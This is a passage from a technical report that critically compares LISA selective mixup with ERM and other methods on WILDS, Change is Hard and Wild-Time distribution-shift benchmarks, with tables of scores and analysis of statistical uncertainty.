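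The damage from a shift is hard to measure because the test domain may simply be more difficult. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense heads of wheat are harder to tell apart. Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the test domains, then scored both models on the same kind of test data. Elsewhere they used a rougher comparison, such as accuracy on new images from the training hospitals.

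The table shows ERM's scores without and with the shift, then the best score under the shift among CORAL, IRM and Group DRO.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain | Score | ERM, no shift | ERM, shift | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photo | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor tissue or not | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
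| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of a cell | Experimental batch | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 128 laboratory results for a molecule | Molecular scaffold | Average precision | 34.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| GlobalWheat | Positions of wheat heads | Place and time | Average accuracy over sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
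| FMoW | Building or land use | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area | Country, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Py150 | Next token of a program | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

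Macro F1 scores each species on both missed and false detections, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. For GlobalWheat, the comparison without a distribution shift required a slightly different test set. On the standard test set, ERM scored 51.2%, about three points higher than Group DRO.

Koh and colleagues made 28 comparisons between ERM and another method on WILDS, and ERM did worse in only four. CORAL beat it on iWildCam, and the other three losses were on CivilComments, where CORAL and IRM also resampled the groups. LISA's results on WILDS are notable because earlier methods designed to handle distribution shifts had mostly failed to beat ERM there.

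### LISA and its competitors

The next table gives Yao and colleagues' results, with standard deviations where available. They used ten training runs for Camelyon17 and three for each of the other datasets. "Best other method" excludes every form of mixup. Fish, the best other method on three datasets, trains the model so that updates from different domains point in similar directions.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon | CivilComments |
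|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 32.3 ± 1.3% | 29.9 ± 0.4% | 53.8 ± 0.8% | 56.0 ± 3.6% |
| Vanilla mixup | 71.2 ± 5.3% | 34.2 ± 0.5% | 26.5 ± 0.5% | 53.3 ± 0.0% | 67.2 ± 1.2% |
| In-group mixup | 75.5 ± 6.7% | 32.2 ± 1.2% | 24.4 ± 0.2% | 53.8 ± 0.6% | 69.2 ± 0.8% |
| DomainMix | 69.7 ± 5.5% | 34.2 ± 0.8% | 30.8 ± 0.4% | 53.3 ± 0.0% | 63.6% |
| Best other method | 74.7 ± 7.1% (Fish) | 34.6 ± 0.2% (Fish) | 28.4 ± 0.3% (CORAL) | 53.8 ± 0.7% (IB-IRM) | 71.1% (Fish) |
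| LISA | **77.1 ± 6.5%** | **35.5 ± 0.7%** | **31.9 ± 0.8%** | **54.7 ± 0.0%** | **72.6 ± 0.1%** |
| Share of ERM's drop that LISA recovers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 46% |

The last row shows LISA's gain over ERM divided by the drop in the WILDS table. LISA is the only method that beats ERM on all five datasets. Fish, its closest competitor on three of them, reaches only 10.1% on RxRx1.

Yao and colleagues reused the WILDS scores for ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO but chose LISA's settings themselves, which may explain some of LISA's lead.

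### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 patches, each 96 pixels square, from microscope slides of lymph nodes. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and networks can easily detect the difference. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell two sets of patches apart. The networks were wrong 1.5% of the time when the sets had the same label but came from different hospitals, and 18.9% of the time when the sets came from the same hospital but only one showed tumors.

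LISA's 6.8-point gain over ERM is barely larger than the standard deviation of either method. With ten runs each, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 13 points. LISA therefore probably beats this version of ERM, but by an uncertain amount. Its leads over in-group mixup (1.6 points) and Fish (2.4 points) are smaller than their standard errors. In the WILDS *get started* guide, the maintainers advise against relying on Camelyon17 alone when trying out methods, because its scores vary so much between seeds.

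ERM's score also depends on the set-up. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)*, an unofficial collection of published scores, lists ERM at 70.3% in a 2022 comparison and 90.2% in a 2023 comparison that used its own tuning procedure. That difference is almost three times LISA's gain. The 2022 comparison also lists UMIX, which mixes random pairs of examples, at 75.1%.

The methods rank differently on the validation hospital. LISA's accuracy there was 81.8%, the second lowest of nine methods and three points below ERM's. A developer who picked the method with the best validation accuracy would have chosen IRM or CORAL (both 86.2%), which had the two lowest test accuracies. Yao and colleagues point out that the gap between validation and test accuracy is much smaller for LISA than for ERM, 4.7 points against 14.6. But almost a third of that difference comes from LISA's lower validation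 accuracy.

### FMoW

In FMoW, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and classify images from 2016 onwards. LISA raises accuracy in the worst of the five regions from ERM's 32.3% to 35.5%, a large gain compared with the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues list ERM at 32.8% in their comparison of mixing methods, which would reduce the gain to 2.7 points.

More than half of LISA's gain does not require a rule for choosing which examples to mix. Vanilla mixup and DomainMix both reach 34.2% worst-group accuracy, and Fish, which does not mix images, reaches 34.6%. LISA leads Fish by less than a point, with only three runs of each method.

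LISA improved worst-region accuracy only in the later years. On validation images from 2013 to 2015, its worst-region accuracy was 48.7%, against 48.9% for ERM. Its average accuracy on the test images was essentially the same as ERM's (52.8% and 53.0%). LISA therefore improved accuracy in the worst region, as a method for uneven performance should, without making the model more accurate overall. It is unclear why the improvement appeared only after 2015.

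### RxRx1

In RxRx1, small differences in temperature, humidity or chemical concentration make each experimental batch of cells look different, even when biologists try to repeat the same procedure. The test images come from 14 new batches.

LISA scores two points higher than ERM on this dataset and 1.1 points higher than DomainMix. IRM, V-REx and Fish all score below ERM, at around 10% or less, so even matching ERM is an achievement.

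LISA helped even more on new images from the training batches, where it scored 41.2% and ERM scored 35.9%. The accuracy gap between training and new batches therefore grew from 6.0 points with ERM to 9.3 with LISA. If LISA worked mainly by removing batch effects, this gap should have narrowed. LISA seems instead to have made the model better at recognizing treatments in general, and part of that improvement carried over to new batches.

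In-group mixup scored 5.5 points lower than ERM. If each training batch has one image per treatment, the two should match, because in-group mixup would blend each image with itself. Either some groups contained more than one image or the two methods differed in another way, so this comparison is poor evidence about the value of mixing across batches.

### Amazon

The Amazon score is designed to show whether a model is less accurate for some reviewers than for others. Koh and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy separately for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten reviewers get at least that accuracy.

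LISA's lead over ERM on this measure amounts to less than one review. The validation set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people, exactly 75 each. The test set also has 100,050 reviews. Yao and colleagues list 1,252 test reviewers, which would mean about 80 reviews each, but this is also the number of training reviewers and may be a copying error. The scores fit 75 reviews per person:

40 / 75 = 53.3%

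41 / 75 = 54.7%

LISA's score of 54.7 ± 0.0% means that the reviewer at the 10th percentile had 41 correct predictions in all three runs. ERM's 53.8 ± 0.8% would result from 40 correct predictions in two runs and 41 in the other. If so, LISA's whole advantage over ERM is one more correct prediction in two of the three runs. Vanilla mixup, DomainMix, Group DRO, V-REx and Fish all had 40 correct in every run.

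The other results do not suggest that LISA improved accuracy for many reviewers, although a change of one review for this reviewer could be part of such an improvement. On the validation reviewers, LISA scored 55.1% and ERM 55.2%. On the test set, LISA's average accuracy was 1.1 points lower than ERM's, or about 1,100 more mistakes.

### CivilComments

CivilComments is the only one of the five datasets with pure subpopulation shift, and it shows by far the largest gain in worst-group accuracy for LISA over ERM, 16.6 points. Other methods achieve most of this gain, with upweighting the two labels reaching 69.2% and Fish 71.1%. LISA's average accuracy is 89.2%, three points below ERM's, or about 4,000 more mistakes among the 133,782 test comments.

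In-group mixup with upweighting is a closer comparison, and it scored 69.3 ± 1.1%. LISA beat it by 3.3 points, a larger margin than on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds or CelebA. This suggests that mixing across groups helps, but Teney and colleagues found that mixing lowered accuracy on CivilComments. The two teams used different networks and sampled the groups differently. Yao and colleagues did not report a run that sampled LISA's groups equally without mixing, which would have shown how much the mixing contributed.

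On this dataset, vanilla mixup without upweighting raises worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ERM, although it lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Adding upweighting reduces the score from 67.2% to 66.1%. Random pairing does not rebalance the data, so the 11 points must come from the blending or from a difference between Yao and colleagues' training runs and the WILDS run that supplied the ERM score. If the training runs account for some of the improvement, less of LISA's gain would be due to LISA itself.

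### Gains without resampling

Resampling cannot explain the gains on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, where LISA paired examples by label alone. Removing a correlation between label and domain cannot explain them either, at least on Camelyon17 and RxRx1, where label and domain are almost independent.

The remaining explanation is that blending images of the same class is a useful form of data augmentation. It gives the network many new examples and, unlike vanilla mixup, does not combine a tumor with healthy tissue. The Camelyon17 results fit this explanation best, because in-group mixup, which never blends images across hospitals, improves accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 6.8 for LISA and only 0.9 for vanilla mixup. The larger improvement on familiar batches in RxRx1 also fits.

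FMoW fits this pattern less well, since vanilla mixup helps there and in-group mixup does not. In-group mixup probably doesn't help because FMoW's training data are spread over so many combinations of label, year and region that it has few images to choose from. Yao and colleagues similarly suggest that ignoring domains helps by giving each image more possible partners.

Pairing examples by label alone still mixes domains by chance. In RxRx1, nearly all partners come from a different batch, so the blends combine two sets of batch effects under one label. This could teach the network to ignore batch effects even though they do not predict the label. In Camelyon17, hospital and label are nearly independent, but other patterns can still be misleading. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that stain color is correlated with the label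 in the training images.

On Camelyon17, Yao and colleagues' measurements give little support to the idea that invariance caused LISA's higher accuracy. The divergence in the network's output scores between hospitals was 1.54 for ERM, 0.79 for vanilla mixup and 0.72 for LISA. Vanilla mixup made the scores almost as similar across hospitals as LISA did, but its accuracy was nearly six points lower.

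### Augmentations designed for a particular shift

LISA needs no knowledge of how hospitals or cameras differ. Gao and colleagues examined how much such knowledge helps. They group image features by whether the features vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in new domains. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the exact arrangement of trees varies from camera to camera and does not help predict the label at other cameras. The habitat also varies, but it is useful everywhere, since a camera in a Guatemalan forest will not photograph a wild African elephant.

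A *targeted augmentation* randomizes the useless features that vary between domains and keeps the useful ones. For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For Camelyon17, they used Stain Color Jitter, an existing technique that randomly changes the colors of the two standard tissue stains but leaves the shapes of the cells intact.

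They justify this approach with a linear model. Each domain has its own useful and useless attributes, drawn independently, and the label depends on the useful ones. With only a few training domains, the two kinds of attribute are correlated by chance, and collecting more examples from the same domains does not help. Suppose an augmentation randomizes everything that varies between domains. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting model's expected squared error in new domains exceeds the best achievable error by

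τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the attributes between domains, γ² is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a domain, and β contains the weights of the useful attributes. The expression does not depend on D, the number of training domains, so adding domains never reduces this excess. With a targeted augmentation, the excess is at most the same expression times a factor that shrinks roughly as log(D)/D.

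Gao and colleagues compared their targeted augmentations with LISA, vanilla mixup, CutMix, several invariance penalties and RandAugment, which applies random standard changes such as rotations. On Camelyon17, targeted augmentation reached 90.5%, and the best of the other methods reached 75.3%. LISA therefore scored at most 75.3% in their experiments, below the 77.1% that Yao and colleagues reported. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation reached a macro F1 of 36.5, against 33.3 for the best of the other methods. Gao and colleagues class LISA as a method that aims for invariance, and most such methods did worse on iWildCam than training without augmentation.

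Gao and colleagues' theory may not describe LISA well, however. They treat LISA as randomizing all features that vary between domains, including habitat. But LISA would blend an elephant photo with one from another camera that had also recorded elephants, so both backgrounds would show a suitable habitat. Their own method restricts backgrounds in the same way. The more important difference is probably that their method keeps the animal intact, whereas LISA overlays it with another animal or covers part of it.

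Restricting the backgrounds accounts for the smaller part of the gain on iWildCam. Training without augmentation scored 30.2, pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7, and restricting the backgrounds raised the score to 36.5. The drawback is that someone must know which features to change. The method for iWildCam also needs an outline of every animal, and neither method transfers to satellite images or product reviews.

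### Unlabelled data and larger models

Version 2.0 of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. The maintainers state on the WILDS home page that the labelled data and metrics are unchanged, so older scores remain comparable. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2022), many methods did no better than ordinary training despite the extra data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, with methods that relied heavily on data augmentation.

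Frequency-Pixel Connect, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, combines unlabelled data with a different kind of mixing. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the image's shapes, and the amplitudes carry much of its style. The method blends some of a training image's amplitudes with those of an image from the target domain, but keeps the training image's phases and label. It then averages the result with an ordinary pixel blend of the two images.

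The network first learns from unlabelled images, including some from the target domain, and then trains on the augmented images. The full method reached 96.3% on Camelyon17 and a macro F1 of 36.3 on iWildCam. Wang and colleagues also tested the method's two kinds of mixing separately.

| Mixing after the same pretraining | Camelyon17 | iWildCam (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 31.2 |
| Pixels only | 69.8% | 29.1 |
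| Amplitudes only | 95.3% | 34.2 |
| Both | 96.3% | 36.3 |

Pixel blending alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by almost 22 points. Unlike LISA, this method cannot match labels, because the target images have none, so a patch labelled healthy may contain part of a tumor. The result supports restricting pixel blends to pairs with the same label. It also suggests that blending only the style of two images may mix domains better than blending their whole content.

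Starting from a large pretrained model helped even more. Gao and colleagues took CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and trained it further on each dataset. Without any special augmentation, it reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 and a macro F1 of 43.5 on iWildCam, and the targeted augmentations raised these scores to 97.1% and 45.5.

| Training method | Addition to ERM on a standard network | Camelyon17 accuracy |
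|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.3% |
| LISA | Blends of images with the same label | 77.1% |
| Stain Color Jitter | Knowledge of how stains vary | 90.5% |
| Frequency-Pixel Connect | Unlabelled target images and blended styles | 96.3% |
| CLIP | A large pretrained model | 96.0% |
| CLIP with Stain Color Jitter | Both | 97.1% |

The rows come from different teams, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from the 70s to the 90s is clear. On FMoW, ERM similarly reached 47.6%, 12 points above LISA's published score, when Crasto and Rolf used a much larger pretrained model.

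Gao and colleagues trained CLIP only with and without targeted augmentation, so these results do not show that LISA is useless with a large model. But with CLIP, only four points of error remain on Camelyon17, so a gain of 6.8 points is no longer possible. iWildCam leaves more room for improvement, since even the best CLIP score there is below 50.

### The leaderboard and the untested datasets

Koh and colleagues set up a public leaderboard where developers can submit results on WILDS. As of spring 2025, the benchmark's code had last been changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software.

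Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, an unofficial ranking, lists LISA at 77.1% as of July 2024. Four other methods, including ERM with targeted augmentation, scored between 92.1% and 95.4%, all with DenseNet-121. LISA was 15 to 18 points behind them on the dataset where it had once made one of its largest gains.

Researchers have tested selective mixup on at least seven of the ten WILDS datasets. Yao and colleagues ran LISA on five, Gao and colleagues ran it on iWildCam, and C-Mixup, the variant for numeric labels, was tested on PovertyMap. The ERM baseline on PovertyMap was higher in the C-Mixup paper (0.50) than in the WILDS paper (0.45).

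Neither the LISA paper nor the C-Mixup paper reports results on the other three, GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150. All three are awkward for a pairing rule:

- GlobalWheat is an object-detection task, so two images with the same label are hard to find.
- In OGB-MolPCBA, each molecule has up to 128 yes-or-no labels, many of them missing, so exact matches may be rare. Two molecules also cannot be averaged atom by atom.
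- In Py150, many positions in a program share the same next token, so partners are easy to find. But the model makes a prediction at every position, and two programs aligned at one token will differ at most of the others.

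## Independent comparisons across many datasets

People who propose a method usually choose the datasets and tune the competing methods themselves, or copy those methods' scores from older papers. A benchmark study limits some of these choices by running every method in one codebase with the same tuning budget. Two large benchmarks include LISA. *Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, covers 12 datasets with different kinds of subpopulation shift, and Wild-Time covers six tasks whose data change over the years. Only *Change is Hard* is fully independent of LISA, because Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn worked on both LISA and Wild-Time.

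### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods and trained more than 10,000 models to find out which methods help with which kind of shift. They split each input x into core features c, such as the shape of a bird, and an attribute a, which is what this report calls the domain. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [ P(c | y) / P(c) ] × [ P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) ] × P(y)

The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate label y. Among examples with the same core features, the second compares how often the domain occurs with that label to how often it occurs overall. The third is the label's share of the data.

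If a Waterbirds photograph is too blurred to show which type of bird it contains, the first factor is 1. Water appears behind 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, so over water the second factor is 3.67. The third factor is the share of waterbirds in the data, 23.2%, and multiplying the three gives an 85% probability that the bird is a waterbird. Over land, the same calculation gives 1.6%. If all four groups were equally common, both probabilities would be 50%. Uneven training data can therefore mislead a model through the second and third factors, which give rise to four kinds of shift.

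| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The domain predicts the label | Hair color and gender in CelebA |
| Attribute imbalance | Some domains are rare | Only about 7% of MultiNLI examples contain a negation |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | About one patient in ten dies in MIMICNotes, a set of hospital notes |
| Attribute generalization | Some domains are missing | Living17 tests a model on kinds of animal absent from training |

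The last of these is close to domain shift, although Yang and colleagues count it as a subpopulation shift. Half of their 12 datasets combine several kinds of shift.

### Scores with domain labels

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings and retrained the best one with three seeds. In the most generous version, methods could use domain labels in training, and the researchers chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set, so these scores are higher than a developer should expect in practice.

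The one new competitor here, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), trains an ordinary ERM model, then retrains only its last layer on group-balanced validation data. The table omits CivilComments, which belongs to WILDS, and three datasets with a reporting problem described below. The last row averages the eight rows above it.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA | Resampling | Reweighting | Group DRO | DFR |
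|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious correlation* | | | | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.2% | 88.7% | 77.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 57.8% | 86.5% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 81.0% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| *Rare labels or domains* | | | | | | | |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 37.4% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
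| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 68.5% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| *Missing domains* | | | | | | | |
| NICO++ | 37.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 37.8% | 23.7% |
| ImageNetBG | 81.0% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Average | 64.9% | 64.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

LISA and reweighting both beat ERM by almost ten points on average. Reweighting needs the same labels as LISA but doesn't mix training examples. LISA does better than reweighting on three of the eight datasets and worse on the other five.

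LISA's largest gains over ERM in the table are on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays from Stanford, and the model has to recognise the roughly 10% that show no sign of disease. Its domains are combinations of race and gender, which barely predict the label (Cramér's V is 0.03), so LISA's pairs have almost no spurious correlation to break. Resampling the two labels equally, without using race or gender, reached 74.3% in another part of the study. Vanilla mixup, which doesn't balance anything, scored 13 points below ERM. LISA's 25-point gain on CheXpert therefore seems to come from balancing.

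MetaShift also has a spurious correlation, but no method improves much on ERM there. In this version, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. ERM already does well on it, which fits Bell and colleagues' finding that the correlation causes little of the dataset's difficulty.

LISA helps less when the main problem is rare domains. It gains 6.5 points on MultiNLI and 1.5 on MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from a Boston hospital. Group DRO gains more on both.

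The results on missing domains are mixed. In ImageNetBG, models train on photographs of nine kinds of object and are tested on the same kinds with swapped backgrounds. The dataset has no domain labels, so LISA could not deliberately pair different backgrounds, and it scored five points lower than ERM. On Living17, which also lacks domain labels, accuracy on the worst class was 11.3% for LISA and 8.7% for ERM.

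LISA gains five points on NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass and water, but vanilla mixup gains exactly as much. The ranking on this dataset may also depend on a handful of photographs. Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test images in each group, but in another part of the study reweighting scored 25.0% in all three runs. Since 25% of 50 is not a whole number, the worst group must have been smaller than intended.

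### Three datasets with two sets of scores

The paper's summary table reports something other than worst-group accuracy for MIMICNotes, Living17 and CXRMultisite. On MIMICNotes, for example, the summary table lists 83.1 for ERM, but the detailed results list a worst-group accuracy of 18.7%. The published averages over all 12 datasets (62.0 for ERM, 69.5 for LISA, 70.8 for reweighting) therefore mix different measures.

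In the detailed results, LISA raises worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes to 58.0%, well above ERM but below resampling (68.0%) and Group DRO (72.6%). Deaths are rare in these data and gender barely predicts who dies, so the gain again probably comes from balancing the labels.

To make CXRMultisite, Yang and colleagues combined the Boston and Stanford X-rays so that 90% of patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90% of those without it come from Stanford. LISA was designed for this kind of correlation, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, the same as ERM's. Both models seem to have predicted "no pneumonia" for every patient, which is correct 98.3% of the time.

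Reweighting reached 19.4% and DFR 22.2%, with standard deviations of eight to ten points, while resampling reached only 1.1%. Pneumonia is so rare in this dataset that the smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images. The settings may also have been chosen to improve the measure in the summary table instead of worst-group accuracy. The cause of the failure is hard to determine because the paper describes LISA in a single sentence, which doesn't mention whether the method drew equal batches from each group, as it did in the original Waterbirds experiments.

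### Scores without domain labels

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with domain labels only in the validation data, and then with none. Without domain labels in training, methods that normally balance groups balance the classes instead.

LISA's scores in both of these versions are identical to vanilla mixup's on every dataset, including the standard deviations. This cannot be a coincidence, because the two methods were tuned over different ranges of settings. The code presumably ran vanilla mixup under LISA's name, so the LISA scores from this part of the study are vanilla mixup scores. The benchmark did not test label-only pairing, which would have been a natural substitute because it needs no domain labels.

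The next table averages the same eight datasets as before.

| Domain labels available for | ERM | Vanilla mixup | LISA | Resampling | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and choosing the model | 64.9% | 64.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 74.3% | 72.3% |
| Choosing the model only | 63.2% | 61.9% | not tested | 67.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% |
| Neither | 62.2% | 61.5% | not tested | 67.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

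DFR's score falls the least without domain labels, but the Waterbirds result makes it look better than it is. The validation images there show each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so balancing the labels also balances the groups, and DFR scores 89.0% with no domain labels. On CelebA, where balancing the labels does not balance the groups, its score falls from 90.4% to 73.7%.

The study also partly addresses the complaint that all these methods depend on a validation set with group labels. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy on the weakest *label* was highest, worst-group accuracy was on average only 2.4 points below what the best stopping point would have given. When they stopped at the highest average accuracy instead, the gap was 10.2 points on average and 30.9 on CheXpert. A developer can therefore choose a model reasonably well without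 knowing the groups, although LISA still needs domain labels in training.

### Better features or a better last layer

DFR's success raises the question of whether the rest of the network needs special training. Yang and colleagues tested this by balancing the data either while the network learned its features or while it learned the final classifier on top of them. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ERM.

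| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and rare labels, ERM's features are good enough that rebalancing the classifier is sufficient. This leaves little for mixing to improve on Waterbirds or CelebA, and DFR beats LISA on both. Welfert and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since they found that balancing and intra-label mixing perform similarly when only the last layer is retrained.

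For rare domains, by contrast, balancing helps only if it changes the features the network learns. LISA, which trains the whole network, beats DFR by 4.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.5 on MIMIC-CXR. This somewhat supports Korakakis and colleagues' argument that blending improves a network's internal representations. But Group DRO also trains the whole network, and it beats LISA on both datasets without blending examples.

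### Costs outside the worst group

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case *precision*. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision for the label where it is lowest. High worst-group accuracy can therefore come with more false alarms or, in a medical setting, more false reassurance.

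On CheXpert, 28.8% of the X-rays classified as disease-free with LISA were actually free of disease, compared with 37.6% with ERM. Reweighting (28.2%) and Group DRO (28.3%) had similarly low figures. All three methods make the model more likely to predict a rare label, so a larger share of those predictions is wrong.

How well LISA's confidence matches its accuracy also varies widely between datasets. *Expected calibration error* measures the typical gap between the two. LISA had the smallest gap of all the methods on Waterbirds (5.4 points, against 12.9 for ERM) but by far the largest on MetaShift (25.4, against 6.3 for ERM and 2.3 for vanilla mixup). Intra-domain pairs always have blended labels, which may make a model less confident, but that doesn't explain why the gap is large on MetaShift and small on Waterbirds.

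### Shifts over time

Wild-Time trains models on earlier years and tests them on later ones. Yao and colleagues chose each method's settings using only held-out data from the training years. For methods such as Group DRO, they treated overlapping windows of time as domains. They ran LISA with label-only pairing because they reasoned that it works well without domain information. LISA's scores therefore measure the effect of blending same-label examples without resampling.

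Three of the tasks have not come up before. FMoW-Time uses satellite images from the WILDS dataset FMoW but splits the years differently. MIMIC-Mortality predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, and HuffPost assigns news headlines to 11 categories. The table gives AUROC for MIMIC-Mortality and accuracy for the other tasks. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Task | ERM, average | Mixup, average | LISA, average | ERM, worst period | Mixup, worst period | LISA, worst period |
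|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 ± 6.2% | 76.7% | 83.7% | 63.1% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 72.9 ± 9.0% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 65.8% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| arXiv | 45.9 ± 1.0% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 45.9% |
| HuffPost | 70.4 ± 1.2% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 ± 0.3% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.3% |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.3 ± 3.5% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 54.0% |

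LISA scores higher than ERM on three tasks and lower on three. Its two largest gains in average score, on Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality, are smaller than the standard deviation across ERM's runs. Its gain on arXiv is about twice ERM's standard deviation. The largest difference in the table relative to ERM's standard deviation is on FMoW-Time, where LISA scores lower.

LISA is not the best of the 13 methods on any task, by average or worst-period score, though it comes second on Yearbook by both measures. No other method is consistently best either. For example, several methods that update a model year by year reach about 50% on arXiv, but most of them do far worse than ERM on FMoW-Time. Yao and colleagues, two of whom had helped to invent LISA, conclude that nothing they tried is consistently more robust than ERM.

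The MIMIC-Readmission row deserves little weight. According to Teney and colleagues, always predicting "not readmitted" would be right for 66.5% of the test patients, and no method in Wild-Time was that accurate. A lower score here may only mean that a model predicted readmission more often.

The Yearbook result is noisy, but it is more credible because Teney and colleagues, using their own code, also found that same-label blending helps on that dataset. On arXiv, however, vanilla mixup scored slightly below ERM in Wild-Time and clearly above it in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

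### How far to trust the rankings

A method's score can vary more between codebases than scores vary between methods. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% in the LISA paper and 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, but 78.6% in Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* benchmark, even though they chose its settings on the test set. Group resampling fell short of its results elsewhere by a similar amount. LISA's ten-point lead over both methods on Waterbirds in that benchmark therefore probably reflects weak runs of its competitors. In LISA's favor, its scores have been steadier, at least on Waterbirds, with 89.2% in its own paper, 88.7% in *Change is Hard* and 87.0% in Bell and colleagues' rerun.

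Tuning can still be unequal when every method gets 16 trials, because someone has to choose the ranges to search. For vanilla mixup, the published range for α, which controls the mixing ratio, runs from 1 to 10,000 and excludes the default value of 0.2. About half of the random draws exceed 100, where nearly every blend is close to half and half. Vanilla mixup may have done better with LISA's range, which runs from 0.1 to 10.

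Both benchmarks also use three seeds per method. In Yang and colleagues' study, the seeds vary only after the settings are fixed, so the standard deviations exclude random variation in the search for those settings. LISA and reweighting differ by one or two points on several datasets, and repeating the whole procedure could easily change those gaps.

Starting from a better pretrained network can also matter more than any of these choices. With a vision transformer (a type of image model), ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion. This gain required no group labels during training.

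In more recent comparisons, Bell et al. (2024) and Tan et al. (2026) also reran LISA instead of copying its scores. Like *Change is Hard*, they found that it performed about as well as simple balancing.
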